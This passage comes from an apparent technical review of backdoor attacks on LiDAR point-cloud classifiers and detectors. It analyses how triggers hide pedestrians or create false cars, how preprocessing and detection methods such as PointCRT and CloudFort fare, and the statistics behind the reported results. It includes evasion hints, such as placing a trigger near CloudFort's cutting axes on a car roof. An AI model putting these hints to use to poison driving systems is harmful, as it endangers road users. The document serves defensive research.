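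Chaturvedi and colleagues compared MOBA with two earlier methods by poisoning models with each. On recordings of cars with MOBA's rear-window plate, the models poisoned with MOBA scored below 10% mAP, while the others still scored between 71% and 87%. If the plate alone were enough to hide a car, all of the models should have failed.

This evidence is indirect because the comparison models were also poisoned, and the scores come from the attack that shrinks boxes. Still, a clean model would probably do at least as well as a model poisoned by a less effective method. This reasoning does not apply to the camera–LiDAR model MVX-Net, because its comparison model scored only 12%.

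Mirage is the most doubtful case. Its random ball hid every triggered pedestrian, but Parsons and Li tested it on a model trained on scans containing that ball. They show results for the benign detector only on scenes without a trigger, so the comparison does not separate the effect of poisoning from that of the ball itself.

Two findings suggest that the ball itself causes many of the missed detections. First, the total share of people whose detection failed hardly depended on the poison rate. Parsons and Li tried 360 combinations, with poison rates from 0.1% (three scans) to 15% (489 scans), and the share was above 80% for most of them. Second, in the *OBJVanish* test, a cube over the torso usually hid a pedestrian from clean detectors.

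The false cars depend more on the poison rate, so poisoning probably contributes to them. Optimisation is not always necessary, though. SECOND detected 56.5% of people as cars with the random ball and 47.5% with the optimised one. When Parsons and Li raised the minimum confidence from 0.1 to 0.5, these rates fell to 8.0% and 25.5%, respectively. Without a control, it is unclear how many of these cars a clean SECOND model would also detect.

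Parsons and Li already had a clean PointPillars model, the public checkpoint they used as their baseline. Testing it with both balls would be a useful control, ideally after the same extra training on unpoisoned scans.

### Small test sets

Chaturvedi and colleagues' best result, 95.9%, probably represents 47 successes in 49 cases. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n cases is

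p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here it runs from 90.4% to 101.5%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. With z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 47/49 and n = 49, this becomes (0.998 ± 0.068)/1.078, or about 86% to 99%. The result is strong evidence that the attack usually works under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show whether the attack succeeds 88% or 98% of the time.

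A control has its own sampling error, so the difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. In Cao and colleagues' road test, the detector missed the printed object in 36 of 36 frames and the control box in 6 of 18. The difference is 67 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 42 to 84.

Both calculations assume independent cases, which successive frames of the same car are not. If each approach supplies m frames and the results within an approach have correlation r, the effective number of independent cases is roughly

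n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If Zhang and colleagues' 187 frames came from three approaches of about 62 frames each, and the correlation r was 0.5, the frames would provide only as much information as about six independent cases. The interval around the 96% success rate would then run from about 56% to nearly 100%. The true correlation is unknown, but readers could estimate it if the results for each approach were published.

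### Frames and time unseen

Even an exact per-frame miss rate does not determine how long a vehicle stays undetected. At 50 km/h, approaching a car from 30 m away to 5 m away takes 1.8 seconds, or 18 frames at ten scans a second. If a detector missed the car in 96% of frames over many such approaches, and each miss were independent, the car would stay undetected for a whole approach about 48% of the time.

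Other patterns are possible with the same rate. The car could stay unseen throughout 96% of approaches if all the detections fell in a few of them, but throughout only 28% if the detections were spread as widely as possible.

Zhang and colleagues' frames may also represent driving at much less than 50 km/h. With three approaches and ten scans a second, their car would have averaged about 14 km/h, which allows far more chances to detect the other vehicle.

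A more informative measure would be the distance at which the detector starts to detect the car consistently. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop, even without any delay, so detection from 10 m would come too late.

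## What voxelization, downsampling and outlier filtering do to triggers

LiDAR software usually processes raw points before passing them to a network. It may thin them out, remove stray ones and group the rest into cells. During training, it often also rotates and rescales them so that the network learns from more varied examples. Developers use these steps to save computation or improve accuracy, but each can also damage a trigger.

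Voxelization, downsampling and outlier filtering can stop a network from learning a trigger at all if they are applied to the training data. If they are applied only at test time, the network already recognises the trigger, so they have to remove it from the input.

### Random downsampling

Random downsampling keeps a fixed number of points and discards the rest. Xiang and colleagues kept 1,024 of the roughly 2,000 points on each ModelNet40 object and 128 points on each KITTI object, in both training and testing. The success rates given earlier for their clusters therefore reflect this loss of points.

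If each point has a 50% chance of surviving, a cluster of m points keeps m/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √m/2. A cluster of 32 therefore keeps about 16, and usually between 10 and 22.

| Points in the cluster | Average number left | Chance that none are left | Chance that fewer than three are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3% | 50% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.2% | 9% |
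| 15 | 7.5 | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 16 | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 8 million |

Losing half the cluster does little harm to the attack, because max-pooling can pass on a feature from a single surviving point. Three of Xiang and colleagues' attacks still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% with clusters of only five points. The earlier estimate for KITTI's sensor was that the rear-window plate gives nine returns at 20 m and two at 40 m, so halving the points would seriously affect it only at 40 m.

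Triggers that involve the whole object should be even less sensitive to downsampling. When Gao and colleagues applied random sampling during training, the attack success rate was 100% for PointBA's ball, 97.3% for its 10° rotation and 96.7% for the IRBA deformation.

Some networks use farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. On a single object, it is likely to pick at least one point from a detached cluster early.

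### Outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal looks for points that are unusually far from their neighbours. For each point i, it calculates dᵢ, the mean distance to the k nearest points, and removes the point if

dᵢ > μ + ασ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the dᵢ, and α sets how strict the filter is. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* uses k = 30 and α = 2. Gao and colleagues also use k = 30 but always remove the 100 points with the largest dᵢ, so even a clean object loses about a tenth of its points.

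A scattered point has no close neighbours, so its dᵢ is large. A cluster of more than k points can survive because its points are neighbours of each other. Suppose that dᵢ on an object averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the cutoff is 0.14 for α = 2. Suppose also that the trigger is a cluster 0.3 from the object, with points about 0.05 apart.

- With 10 points in the cluster, each has 9 neighbours inside it and must take the other 21 from the object. Its dᵢ is at least (9 × 0.05 + 21 × 0.3)/30 = 0.225, so the filter removes it.
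- With 32 points, all 30 neighbours are inside the cluster. Its dᵢ is about 0.05, so the filter keeps it.
- If random downsampling first cuts the 32 points to 16, dᵢ rises to at least 0.175 and the filter removes them.

Studies disagree about whether outlier removal stops added clusters, probably because they used different cluster sizes and different values of k, the number of neighbours the filter checks. Gao and colleagues' version of PointBA's ball had only about ten points, and filtering the training data with k = 30 lowered its ASR from 100% to 17.2%. Xiang and colleagues used 32 points and tested a filter with k = 2, so nearly every trigger point still had enough neighbours in the cluster after downsampling.

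Their filter also removes points that are too close together, because it keeps only those with dᵢ within 1.1 standard deviations of the mean. In the example, it would remove the 32-point cluster, since 0.05 is below 0.10 − 1.1 × 0.02 = 0.078. An attacker can avoid this by matching the cluster's density to the object's, as Xiang and colleagues did for three of their four shapes. On ModelNet40 with PointNet, the filter lowered the mean ASR of those three shapes from 95–96% to 87–94%. For the fixed-size sphere, the mean fell from 94% to 31%.

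The fixed sphere did worst on sofas (2%), night stands (8%) and vases (9%), and best on airplanes (63%). A bulky object has more surface for the same number of points, so its points are farther apart and a small sphere looks too dense beside them. On KITTI objects, the filter hardly affected the fixed sphere, whose success rate was 97% for humans and 88% for vehicles.

The number of points also matters for this filter. A cluster needs at least three points for each to have two neighbours inside it, and a cluster of five has only an even chance of keeping at least three after downsampling. Xiang and colleagues varied the cluster size for three attacks, and all three had an ASR above 80% when the cluster had at least 15 points.

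A real object matches the point density of its surroundings without any design work, because the sensor samples it at the same angular spacing as the car or person beside it. An exercise ball on a car's roof touches the car and gives about 72 returns at 20 m, so the filter's success against a ten-point digital ball is weak evidence that it would remove the exercise ball.

### Random rotation and deformation

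Random rotation during training weakens a rotation trigger because it turns clean objects to the trigger's angle while keeping their correct labels, and because it spreads the poisoned objects over many angles. The range of rotation has to extend well past the trigger's angle. Gao and colleagues' 10° trigger survived random rotations of up to 10° but not 20°, and its ASR was only 3.4% with rotations of up to 360°.

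A similar pattern appeared when a defender who knew about IRBA added random deformations of the same kind to the training data. IRBA rotates by 5° and enlarges by a factor of 5.

| Range of the defender's random deformations | IRBA's ASR |
|---|---|
| Rotation −5° to 5°, enlargement 1 to 5 | 81–91% |
| Rotation −10° to 10°, enlargement 1 to 10 | 55–80% |

The attacker's settings are at the edge of the narrower range but inside the wider one, which may be why the wider range works better. Clean accuracy stayed at 91.7% or higher in all these tests, so the defence does it little harm. However, the backdoor still works more than half the time, and the defender has to guess the type of deformation. When the defender blended the deformed copies with equal weights, instead of giving nearby anchors more weight as IRBA does, the ASR stayed at 89–98%.

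### The triggers compared

The table combines results from three studies with different conditions. Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet on ModelNet40 and used the filter only at test time, on objects they had already downsampled. The table shows their means over seven class pairs. Gao and colleagues attacked PointNet++ on ModelNet10 with 10% of the data poisoned, and the SRBA study attacked PointNet on KITTI objects with 5% poisoned. The last two studies applied the processing during training.

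The last column adds rotation about all three axes, scaling, shifting, random removal of points and small random movements of each point.

| Trigger | No filter or rotation | Outlier removal | Outlier removal and rotation up to 20° | All seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Xiang and colleagues, ModelNet40** | | | | |
| Cluster of fixed size | 94.0% | 31.0% | – | – |
| Clusters of matched density | 94.9–96.0% | 86.6–93.6% | – | – |
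| **Gao and colleagues, ModelNet10** | | | | |
| PointBA ball | 100% | 17.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| PointBA rotation | 98.3% | 98.6% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| IRBA | 98.1% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 47.5% |
| **SRBA study, KITTI objects** | | | | |
| PointBA ball | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| PointBA rotation | 62.8% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| IRBA | 74.3% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 21.6% |
| MirrorAttack | 86.1% | 75.4% | 75.9% | 3.8% |
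| SRBA intensity shift | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

MirrorAttack, like iBA, uses an autoencoder's reconstruction errors as the trigger.

The ball and rotation triggers each fail against the operation that targets them, but IRBA survives outlier removal and small rotations in both studies. When Gao and colleagues combined these two operations in tests on three datasets and four networks, IRBA's ASR was 73–99%, compared with 6–30% for the ball and 4–15% for the rotation. IRBA weakens mainly when the developer adds rotation about all three axes, which lowered its ASR to 72.4% on ModelNet10 and 50.3% on KITTI. None of the steps affects SRBA.

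In the SRBA tests, rotation about all three axes as a defence lowered accuracy on clean KITTI objects by roughly five to eight percentage points. Cars and pedestrians are almost always upright, and a network trained on upside-down ones is less able to use orientation as a clue.

### False labels that remain after filtering

Removing a trigger from the training data leaves the wrong label in place. For example, if the trigger is a ball placed beside a chair that is labelled as a table, a filter that deletes the ball leaves an ordinary mislabelled chair.

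In Gao and colleagues' tests on ModelNet10, outlier removal lowered PointNet++'s clean accuracy from 93.2% to 84.4% when the training data contained the ball trigger. The same filter lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 92.9% when the data contained IRBA triggers. The filter itself therefore does little damage, and most of the loss with the ball probably comes from the mislabelled objects.

The same labels may account for some of the remaining ASR. A network trained on many objects falsely labelled as tables may sometimes misclassify other objects as tables, even if it has learned nothing about the trigger. Clean-label attacks would not cause this problem, because their annotations are correct.

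### Grouping points into voxels and pillars

Voxelization can discard the exact arrangement of a trigger's points. In PIXOR's occupied-or-empty grid, extra points in an occupied cell do not change its value, whereas PointPillars keeps more detail about each point. A trigger based on tiny displacements should therefore lose more of its effect in PIXOR, although the experiments with deformation triggers tested classifiers, not these detectors.

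Large physical triggers have little to fear from the grid. Seen from above, a ball of radius r is a disc, and with pillars of side a it touches on average

(πr² + 4ra + a²) / a²

pillars. For the 0.4 m ball and PointPillars' 0.16 m pillars, this is about 31. The sensor sees only the near half of the ball, which touches about 18.

At 10 m, the ball's returns average 16 per pillar, and the fullest pillar could hold about 58, well below PointPillars' limit of 100. By this estimate, the limit starts to discard the ball's points only when it is closer than about 7.6 m. At 5 m, the fullest pillar might receive 230 returns and lose 130 of them, but the 100 that remain would still show that something is there. (Returns from the car below share the same pillars, so the limit might apply slightly earlier.)

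The limit of 12,000 pillars per scan could remove parts of a trigger. If a scan filled 15,000 pillars, each pillar would have a 20% chance of being discarded. The ball would lose three or four of its 18 pillars on average. A plate that occupied only three pillars would disappear in about one scan in 125.

Such limits are partly why Parsons and Li inserted several copies of each point in Mirage's trigger. In their 360 combinations of settings, the median rate of false cars rose with the number of copies:

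| Points inserted per optimised point | Median rate of false cars |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 33% |

Parsons and Li interpret this as better survival through sampling and pillar formation. But the limit of 100 points per pillar probably discarded few or none of the points. A ball of 1 m radius covers an area equal to about 123 pillars, so even 1,000 points average only eight per pillar. If they are spread evenly through the ball, the fullest pillar holds about 12.

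Max-pooling may also explain the small gain from using more than one copy. The copies differ from the original by only millimetres, so nearly all of them fall in the same pillar and produce almost the same features. A copy shifted 3 mm along each horizontal axis has only about a 4% chance of landing in a different pillar. Halving the number of points may have mattered more because it removes distinct positions.

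### Success on different detectors

Two attacks worked better on PointPillars than on a voxel-based detector. Zhang and colleagues' rooftop ball trigger hid 83% of vehicles from PointPillars and 63% from VoxelNet. Under the Mirage attack, PointPillars misclassified more people as cars than SECOND did.

The Mirage comparison understates the difficulty of attacking SECOND, because Parsons and Li made almost every setting more favourable to the attacker:

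| | PointPillars | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned scans | 0.5% | 10% |
| Radius of the trigger | 1.0 m | 1.25 m |
| Points inserted | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Maximum distance of the false car | 3 m | 5 m |
| Overlap needed for the person to count as detected | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Person reported as a car | 73% | 47.5% |
| Person missed, with or without a false car | 99% | 74.5% |

Parsons and Li attribute the difference to how the detectors treat height. PointPillars combines all the points in a vertical column before it compares neighbouring columns, so they argue that a dense ball registers mainly through its footprint on the ground. SECOND keeps separate voxels at different heights and compares them with 3D convolutions, so a ball without a car's vertical structure should produce a weaker response.

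This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. PointPillars can also use height information, since each point's height is one of its inputs. The two detectors differ in other ways, and each result comes from a single training run.

Chaturvedi and colleagues' rear-window plate did not follow the same pattern. Its success rates on PointPillars, VoxelNet and SECOND were within four percentage points of each other. These rates are too close to rank the detectors, but they show that voxels do not reliably protect a detector. A better test would be to train one detector several times with the same trigger and poison rate, changing only the cell height.

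### Networks that restore damaged point clouds

DUP-Net and IF-Defense defend against adversarial examples by trying to repair the point cloud before classification. DUP-Net removes outliers, then uses a neural network to add points to the object. IF-Defense estimates the object's surface with a neural network called an implicit function, then moves the points towards that surface.

Gao and colleagues tested DUP-Net during training on ModelNet10. They increased each object from 1,024 to 2,048 points and attacked PointNet++.

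| Trigger | Outlier removal alone | DUP-Net | Outlier removal and rotation | DUP-Net, outlier removal and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA ball | 17.2% | 14.4% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| PointBA rotation | 98.6% | 98.7% | 8.4% | 39.5% |
| IRBA | 97.2% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 98.1% |

Nearly all of DUP-Net's effect on the ball trigger seems to come from outlier removal, and the points it adds do nothing to stop the other two triggers. This makes sense because the network fills in the surface it receives, and a rotated or bent chair still has a continuous surface. The rotation trigger even survived better when DUP-Net preceded random rotation, though the experiment does not show why.

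Parsons and Li consider both methods natural candidates for removing Mirage's dense cluster, but they tested neither. They point out that such methods were designed for single objects with a few thousand points, while a driving scan has around 100,000. A restorer for driving would also have to group points by object, and might treat a ball on a roof as a genuine part of the scene.

### Backdoors in the restoring network

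A network that reconstructs point clouds can itself contain a backdoor. In September 2026, *Information Blackhole* demonstrated this with two autoencoders, FoldingNet and PointDiffusion. The attacker controls their training and chooses the shape, such as a computer monitor, that the autoencoders should output for any object with the trigger.

The study poisoned 10% of the training data. With a ball as the trigger on ModelNet10, FoldingNet reproduced the attacker's target shape, a monitor, more accurately than it reconstructed clean objects. The Chamfer distance was 0.0015 for the monitor and 0.0054 for clean objects. Training included rotation about the vertical axis and small random movements of the points, but neither prevented the backdoor.

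The tendency to rebuild the original object weakened IRBA's trigger, but it depended on how strongly the trigger deformed the object. Reducing IRBA's anchors from 16 to 12, which bends the object more, moved the output from the original shape towards the target.

The study then added a penalty during training to make the internal codes of triggered objects resemble samples from a single Gaussian distribution, which leaves less room for information about the original shape. With FoldingNet, the penalty brought the output closer to the target in all nine combinations of dataset and trigger. The largest improvement was for IRBA on ShapeNetPart, where the distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0138. Errors on clean objects changed little, but both networks compared were backdoored, so the result does not show how much the backdoor itself harmed normal reconstruction.

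These experiments did not include DUP-Net or IF-Defense, and they did not test the altered output on a classifier or detector. They do show why a developer should not assume that a downloaded restoration network is a neutral filter. A backdoored network could turn a pedestrian's point cloud containing the trigger into the shape of a car, which would mislead even a cleanly trained classifier.

### The cost for distant pedestrians

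Strong filtering also removes returns from real objects. By the earlier estimate for KITTI's sensor, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall gives about 30 returns at 40 m and 13 at 60 m. Discarding half of all points would leave about 15 and 7. Parsons and Li raise the same objection to filtering as a defence against Mirage, because its targets are pedestrians and cyclists, but they do not measure the loss.

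Outlier removal could be worse than random downsampling. With k = 30, a point needs 30 close neighbours, and beyond about 39 m a pedestrian has too few returns to supply them. The filter then takes the rest from the road or other objects, as it did for the ten-point ball. At 60 m, each point on the pedestrian has only 12 neighbours on the same person.

Using a smaller k would help, but distant returns are also farther apart, so a single cutoff for the whole scan would remove more points from distant objects. Adjusting the cutoff for distance would protect distant pedestrians, but it would also spare most physical triggers, because their returns have the normal spacing for their distance.

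## Detecting triggered inputs and poisoned models

Filtering and random rotation treat every input the same way, whether or not it contains a trigger. A developer can also look for the tampering itself in the training data, in a finished model, or in a new input while the model is in use, and each of these tasks requires different access.

| What the developer checks | Access needed | Result | Methods |
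|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The training set and a model trained on it | A list of suspect samples | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, FLARE |
| A finished model | The model's scores and gradients, and a few clean objects | A verdict and a likely target class | Trigger reverse-engineering |
| A new input | The model's outputs for altered copies of the input | An alarm or a corrected label | STRIP, PointCRT, CloudFort |

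A company that buys a trained model can rarely inspect its training data, so it usually can't perform the first task. The point-cloud tests of these methods all used classifiers, so they don't show whether the methods would work on a driving detector.

### Screening the training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both come from research on images. Each method runs every training sample through the trained network, records the features from one of the later layers, and compares the features of samples with the same label.

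Activation clustering divides each class into two groups with similar features. A small, well-separated group is suspicious. Spectral signatures gives each sample a score instead:

score(x) = ((φ(x) − μ) · v)²,

where φ(x) is the sample's features, μ is the mean for its class, and v is the direction in which the class varies most. The developer removes the samples with the highest scores.

Both methods work better when the poisoned samples have false labels. A chair labelled as a toilet may still have many of the features of a chair, which makes it unusual among toilets. With correct labels, only the trigger distinguishes a poisoned sample from the rest of its class. PointCBA might be easier to detect than other clean-label attacks, because its rotations make the poisoned objects unusual for their class.

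Screening can fail even when poisoned samples have false labels. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* tested spectral signatures on 3,000 clean samples and 500 samples with its own trigger, which shifts intensity or surface normals. The two groups' scores did not clearly differ.

Feng and colleagues tested a newer method, FLARE, which combines unusual activations from all hidden layers. It splits samples into two groups and treats the more stable one as poisoned. With DGCNN on ModelNet40, it found 62% of the samples poisoned with a rotation, 57% of those with a ball, 48% for IRBA, 38% for IBAPC and 30% for SPBA. Feng and colleagues do not report how many clean samples it flagged.

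Finding half the poisoned samples may achieve very little. About 984 objects, or 10% of the training data, had been poisoned, so removing 57% of the ball samples would leave about 424, or 4.6% of the remaining data. That is probably still enough for the attack to work. When Shan and colleagues retested the ball trigger that Li and colleagues introduced in *PointBA*, its attack success rate (ASR) against PointNet was at least 99.9% at a poison rate of only 1%.

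### Reconstructing the trigger from a model

A developer without the training data can search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for images, looks for a mask m and a pattern p that make many clean images look like class t to the network:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp, minimising the mean loss of f(x′) for class t + λ|m|.

The mask determines which pixels to replace, and the penalty λ|m| keeps their number small. The developer repeats the search for every class. Making the model assign most images to a given class normally requires a large patch, but a small one is enough if a backdoor targets that class, so a class that needs an unusually small mask is suspicious.

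In a point cloud, the unknown trigger is a set of extra points rather than a pixel mask, and the set could have any size, shape and position. In their later paper on detection, Xiang and colleagues simplify the problem by searching for the position c of a single added point, because their attack depended much more on the cluster's position than on its shape.

They also search by source class, because for many pairs of classes no nearby point turns one into the other. For each source class s, the search finds a point that makes the classifier choose any wrong class, by minimising

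sum over X of [h(s) − max h(k)] + λ · sum over X of d(c, X),

where h(k) is the classifier's raw score for class k once the point is added to object X, and the maximum is over all classes except s. The bracket is negative when the classifier gets the object wrong. As in the attack, d(c, X) is the distance to the nearest point of the object.

As the algorithm moves c along the gradient, it multiplies λ by 1.5 to pull the point closer if at least 90% of the objects are misclassified, and otherwise divides λ by 1.5. It keeps the closest position that meets the 90% condition, and the most common wrong label becomes the suspected target class. For ModelNet40, this takes 40 searches rather than the 1,560 needed to test every pair of classes in both directions.

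A nearby position is not enough to prove an attack, because clean classifiers can have intrinsic backdoors between similar classes. Xiang and colleagues use two further clues. The position for an intrinsic backdoor tends to be close to objects of the target class as well. It also tends to vary from object to object, while an attacker's trigger has one position for all of them. Their statistic combines three quantities:

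r = w · r_t / r_s.

- r_s is the mean distance from the position to objects of the source class.
- r_t is the mean distance to objects of the suspected target class.
- w measures how well the position agrees in direction with those found by searching for each object separately. It runs from 0 for the class with the worst agreement to 1 for the best.

These invented values show how the statistic works:

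| | r_s | r_t | w | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Class with an intrinsic backdoor | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Source class of an attack | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The distance r_s alone would make the last two classes look equally suspicious.

To decide whether the largest r is abnormal, the detector fits a gamma distribution to the values for the other classes. It leaves out every class with the same suspected target, since one trigger often works on several source classes. With K classes, J of them left out, and G as the fitted cumulative distribution, the p-value is

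p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K−J).

If K is 40 and J is 2, a value that only 1% of ordinary classes would exceed gives p = 1 − 0.99³⁸ = 0.32, which is unremarkable among so many classes. A value that only 0.01% would exceed gives p = 0.004.

The test covered nine attacked ModelNet40 classifiers and nine clean ones. Each group had seven PointNets, one PointNet++ and one DGCNN. The detector used ten clean objects per class. This table shows how many classifiers had a p-value below 0.05 with the full statistic and with simpler versions of it.

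| Statistic | Attacked classifiers detected | Clean classifiers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r_s | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| r_t/r_s | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| w/r_s | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| w · r_t/r_s | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The full statistic missed one attack, which had a p-value of 0.054, and the detector identified the correct target class for all the others. These are good results, but nine clean classifiers are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 28% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the nine.

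All nine attacks used Xiang and colleagues' own cluster trigger. The search would probably miss triggers based on a rotation, a bend or a change in intensity, because a single added point cannot reproduce them.

Even if the search found PointBA's ball trigger, the detector's statistical test could still fail. The ball works on every class except the target, so nearly all the classes might have the same suspected target. The detector would then exclude them all and have almost nothing left to fit its distribution to.

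### Testing an input by corrupting it

A developer who cannot rule out that a model is poisoned can still check each input for a trigger. STRIP, another method from image research, combines the input with various clean samples and measures how much the predictions vary. If they hardly vary, something in the input is overriding the other content.

*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* found that STRIP could detect PointBA's ball but not the paper's own intensity trigger. STRIP combines the input with other objects, which disrupts the intensity pattern, so the predictions vary as they do for a clean input. Similarly, a heat map of the points that most influenced the prediction highlighted the ball, but for the intensity trigger the influential points were scattered over the object.

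Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, corrupted images instead of combining them. An overlapping team, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), adapted the idea to point clouds in *PointCRT* after finding that image methods did not work well on them. Their method has three steps.

1. **Corrupt the input.** The program makes copies with different types of damage, each at increasing severity.
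2. **Record when the label changes.** For each type of damage, it notes the lowest severity that changes the classifier's label. These numbers form the input's corruption robustness score.
3. **Classify the score.** A second, small classifier decides whether the pattern of numbers is normal.

In this invented example, severity runs from 1 to 5:

| | Noise | Missing points | Rotation | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
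| Clean chair | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chair with a ball, classified as a toilet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Noise and missing points soon make a clean chair hard to recognise. An object with the trigger ball keeps its false label for longer because that label depends on the ball, which can survive a lot of damage. The detection method relies on clean objects having similar scores across different backdoored models, so that a second classifier can learn which scores are normal.

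Hu and colleagues' code for PointCRT takes its corruptions from ModelNet40-C, a benchmark of 15 common corruption types that Sun, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*. If PointCRT used all 15 types at five severities, each input would need up to 75 extra predictions.

*PointCRT* reports an average AUC above 0.934 and an F1 score above 0.864. The AUC is the chance that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of triggered inputs detected:

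F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Feng and colleagues later ran PointCRT against five attacks:

| Trigger | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PointBA ball | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| IRBA | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| IBAPC | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| SPBA | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| PointBA rotation | 72.9% | 77.8% |

The rotation result is worse than it looks, because if half the test inputs were triggered, a program that flagged every input would have an F1 of 67%, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

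The false alarm rate matters more on the road, where almost every object is clean, but neither measure gives it. If Feng and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and triggered objects, and precision and recall were both 95.9% for the ball, PointCRT would flag about 4% of clean objects. A vehicle that checked 20 clean objects in each of ten scans a second would get about eight false alarms a second.

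An attacker could also try to give triggered inputs a normal score. *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds* (Gao, Xia and Pan, 2025) presents a backdoor that resists corruption, but resistance alone might make a triggered input stand out more. To evade PointCRT, the trigger should stop working at about the same corruption severity that would stop the classifier from recognising a clean object.

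### CloudFort's partial copies

*CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removes parts of the object instead of corrupting all of it. It works without clean samples or the training data, and is designed to recover the correct label as well as detect the trigger.

CloudFort cuts the space around the object into eight regions with three perpendicular planes. It makes eight copies of the object, each with the points in one region removed. It repeats this three more times, with the planes turned by 45° about the x-axis, the y-axis or the z-axis. The classifier then labels each of the 32 copies.

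Suppose a ball makes the classifier label a person as a car. Ideally, in each of the four arrangements, the classifier labels the seven copies that still contain the ball "car" and the one without it "person". The totals are then 28 for "car" and 4 for "person".

The decision depends on the number of arrangements whose copies get more than one label, γ, and the number of different labels overall, δ. CloudFort decides that a trigger is present if

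γ = 3 and δ ≤ 3, or γ = 4 and δ ≤ 4.

More varied labels suggest that the cuts removed something important from a clean object. If CloudFort finds a trigger, it chooses the label whose total is closest to 4, which is "person" here. Otherwise it keeps the classifier's label for the complete object.

Lan and colleagues tested eight class pairs from ModelNet40 with Xiang and colleagues' 32-point cluster, which normally succeeds at least 87% of the time. The defence worked on seven of the pairs, which the first three columns cover.

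| Network | ASR with CloudFort | Triggered objects given the right label | Accuracy on clean objects | ASR, car to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0–14% | 75–100% | 79–82% | 94% |
| PointNet++ | 0–5% | 85–100% | 84–85% | 76% |
| DGCNN | 0–9% | 75–95% | 79–81% | 63% |

Several source classes seem to have had only about 20 test objects each, since nearly all their rates are multiples of 5%. A difference of 5 percentage points between two results may therefore come from a single object.

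#### False alarms

Lan and colleagues do not report false alarms separately, and they describe the loss of clean accuracy as insignificant. But Feng and colleagues measured 89–91% accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects for the same three networks without a defence, which suggests a loss of roughly 6 to 11 percentage points. This is only an estimate because the two studies trained their networks separately.

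Any such loss must come from false alarms, because CloudFort keeps the classifier's own label unless it finds a trigger. For example, the classifier might label 29 copies of a clean chair "chair" and three copies "toilet", one in each of three arrangements. Then γ is 3 and δ is 2, so CloudFort wrongly finds a trigger. It chooses "toilet" because that label's count, 3, is closer to 4 than the count for "chair", 29.

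Using four arrangements reduces this problem. A version with only the first arrangement defended against the attacks about as well, but its clean accuracy on PointNet was 72–80%, compared with 79–82% for the full version.

#### The car-to-plant attack

Lan and colleagues suggest that CloudFort failed on this pair because cars and plants have similar features. They support this with a two-dimensional map of PointNet's features, in which one car lies among the plants. The maps for two other target classes, flower pot and bathtub, show no such overlap, and the ASR for those classes was only 6% and 18%. However, one unusual car cannot explain a 94% ASR.

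The trigger's position might explain the failure better. If the cutting planes pass through the object's centre, each of the x-, y- and z-axes lies in at least one plane in every arrangement. A cluster centred on one of these axes is therefore split in all four arrangements. Removing any one region leaves at least half of the cluster's points, and max-pooling can still pass on the trigger's features from those points.

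An optimised trigger position near an axis would explain why CloudFort failed on all three networks. If that is the reason, an attacker who knew about CloudFort could deliberately choose such a position, for example directly above the middle of a car's roof.

CloudFort's other limitation is that it works only against compact triggers. A rotation or deformation affects the whole object, so removing an eighth of the space would leave most of the trigger. Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort only on cluster triggers.

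### Applying these methods to detectors

Parsons and Li argue that existing defences would do little against Mirage, largely because most of them assume that each input has one label. A detector outputs a varying number of boxes, so it is unclear which value a defence should cluster or put to a vote. They did not run any of the defences to test this argument.

A defence could get around the problem by turning a set of boxes into a simple outcome for each person, as their success measure does.

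CloudFort could remove parts of the point cloud around each detected object, but it would need 33 predictions, including the one for the complete scan. Running them one after another at PointPillars' speed of 62 scans a second would take about half a second, while the sensor delivers a new scan every tenth of a second. If a trigger has hidden the object, CloudFort also has nothing to partition unless another source, such as a camera, indicates where to look.

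Parsons and Li make a stronger argument about screening the training data. Mirage's trigger occupies a small part of a scene with many normal objects, so features averaged over the whole scene would hardly show it. A developer could compare the features of individual cars, but very few of those cars would be poisoned. KITTI has about 3.8 labelled cars per frame, so Mirage's 16 poisoned cars would be among roughly 12,000, and all 16 have the correct label.

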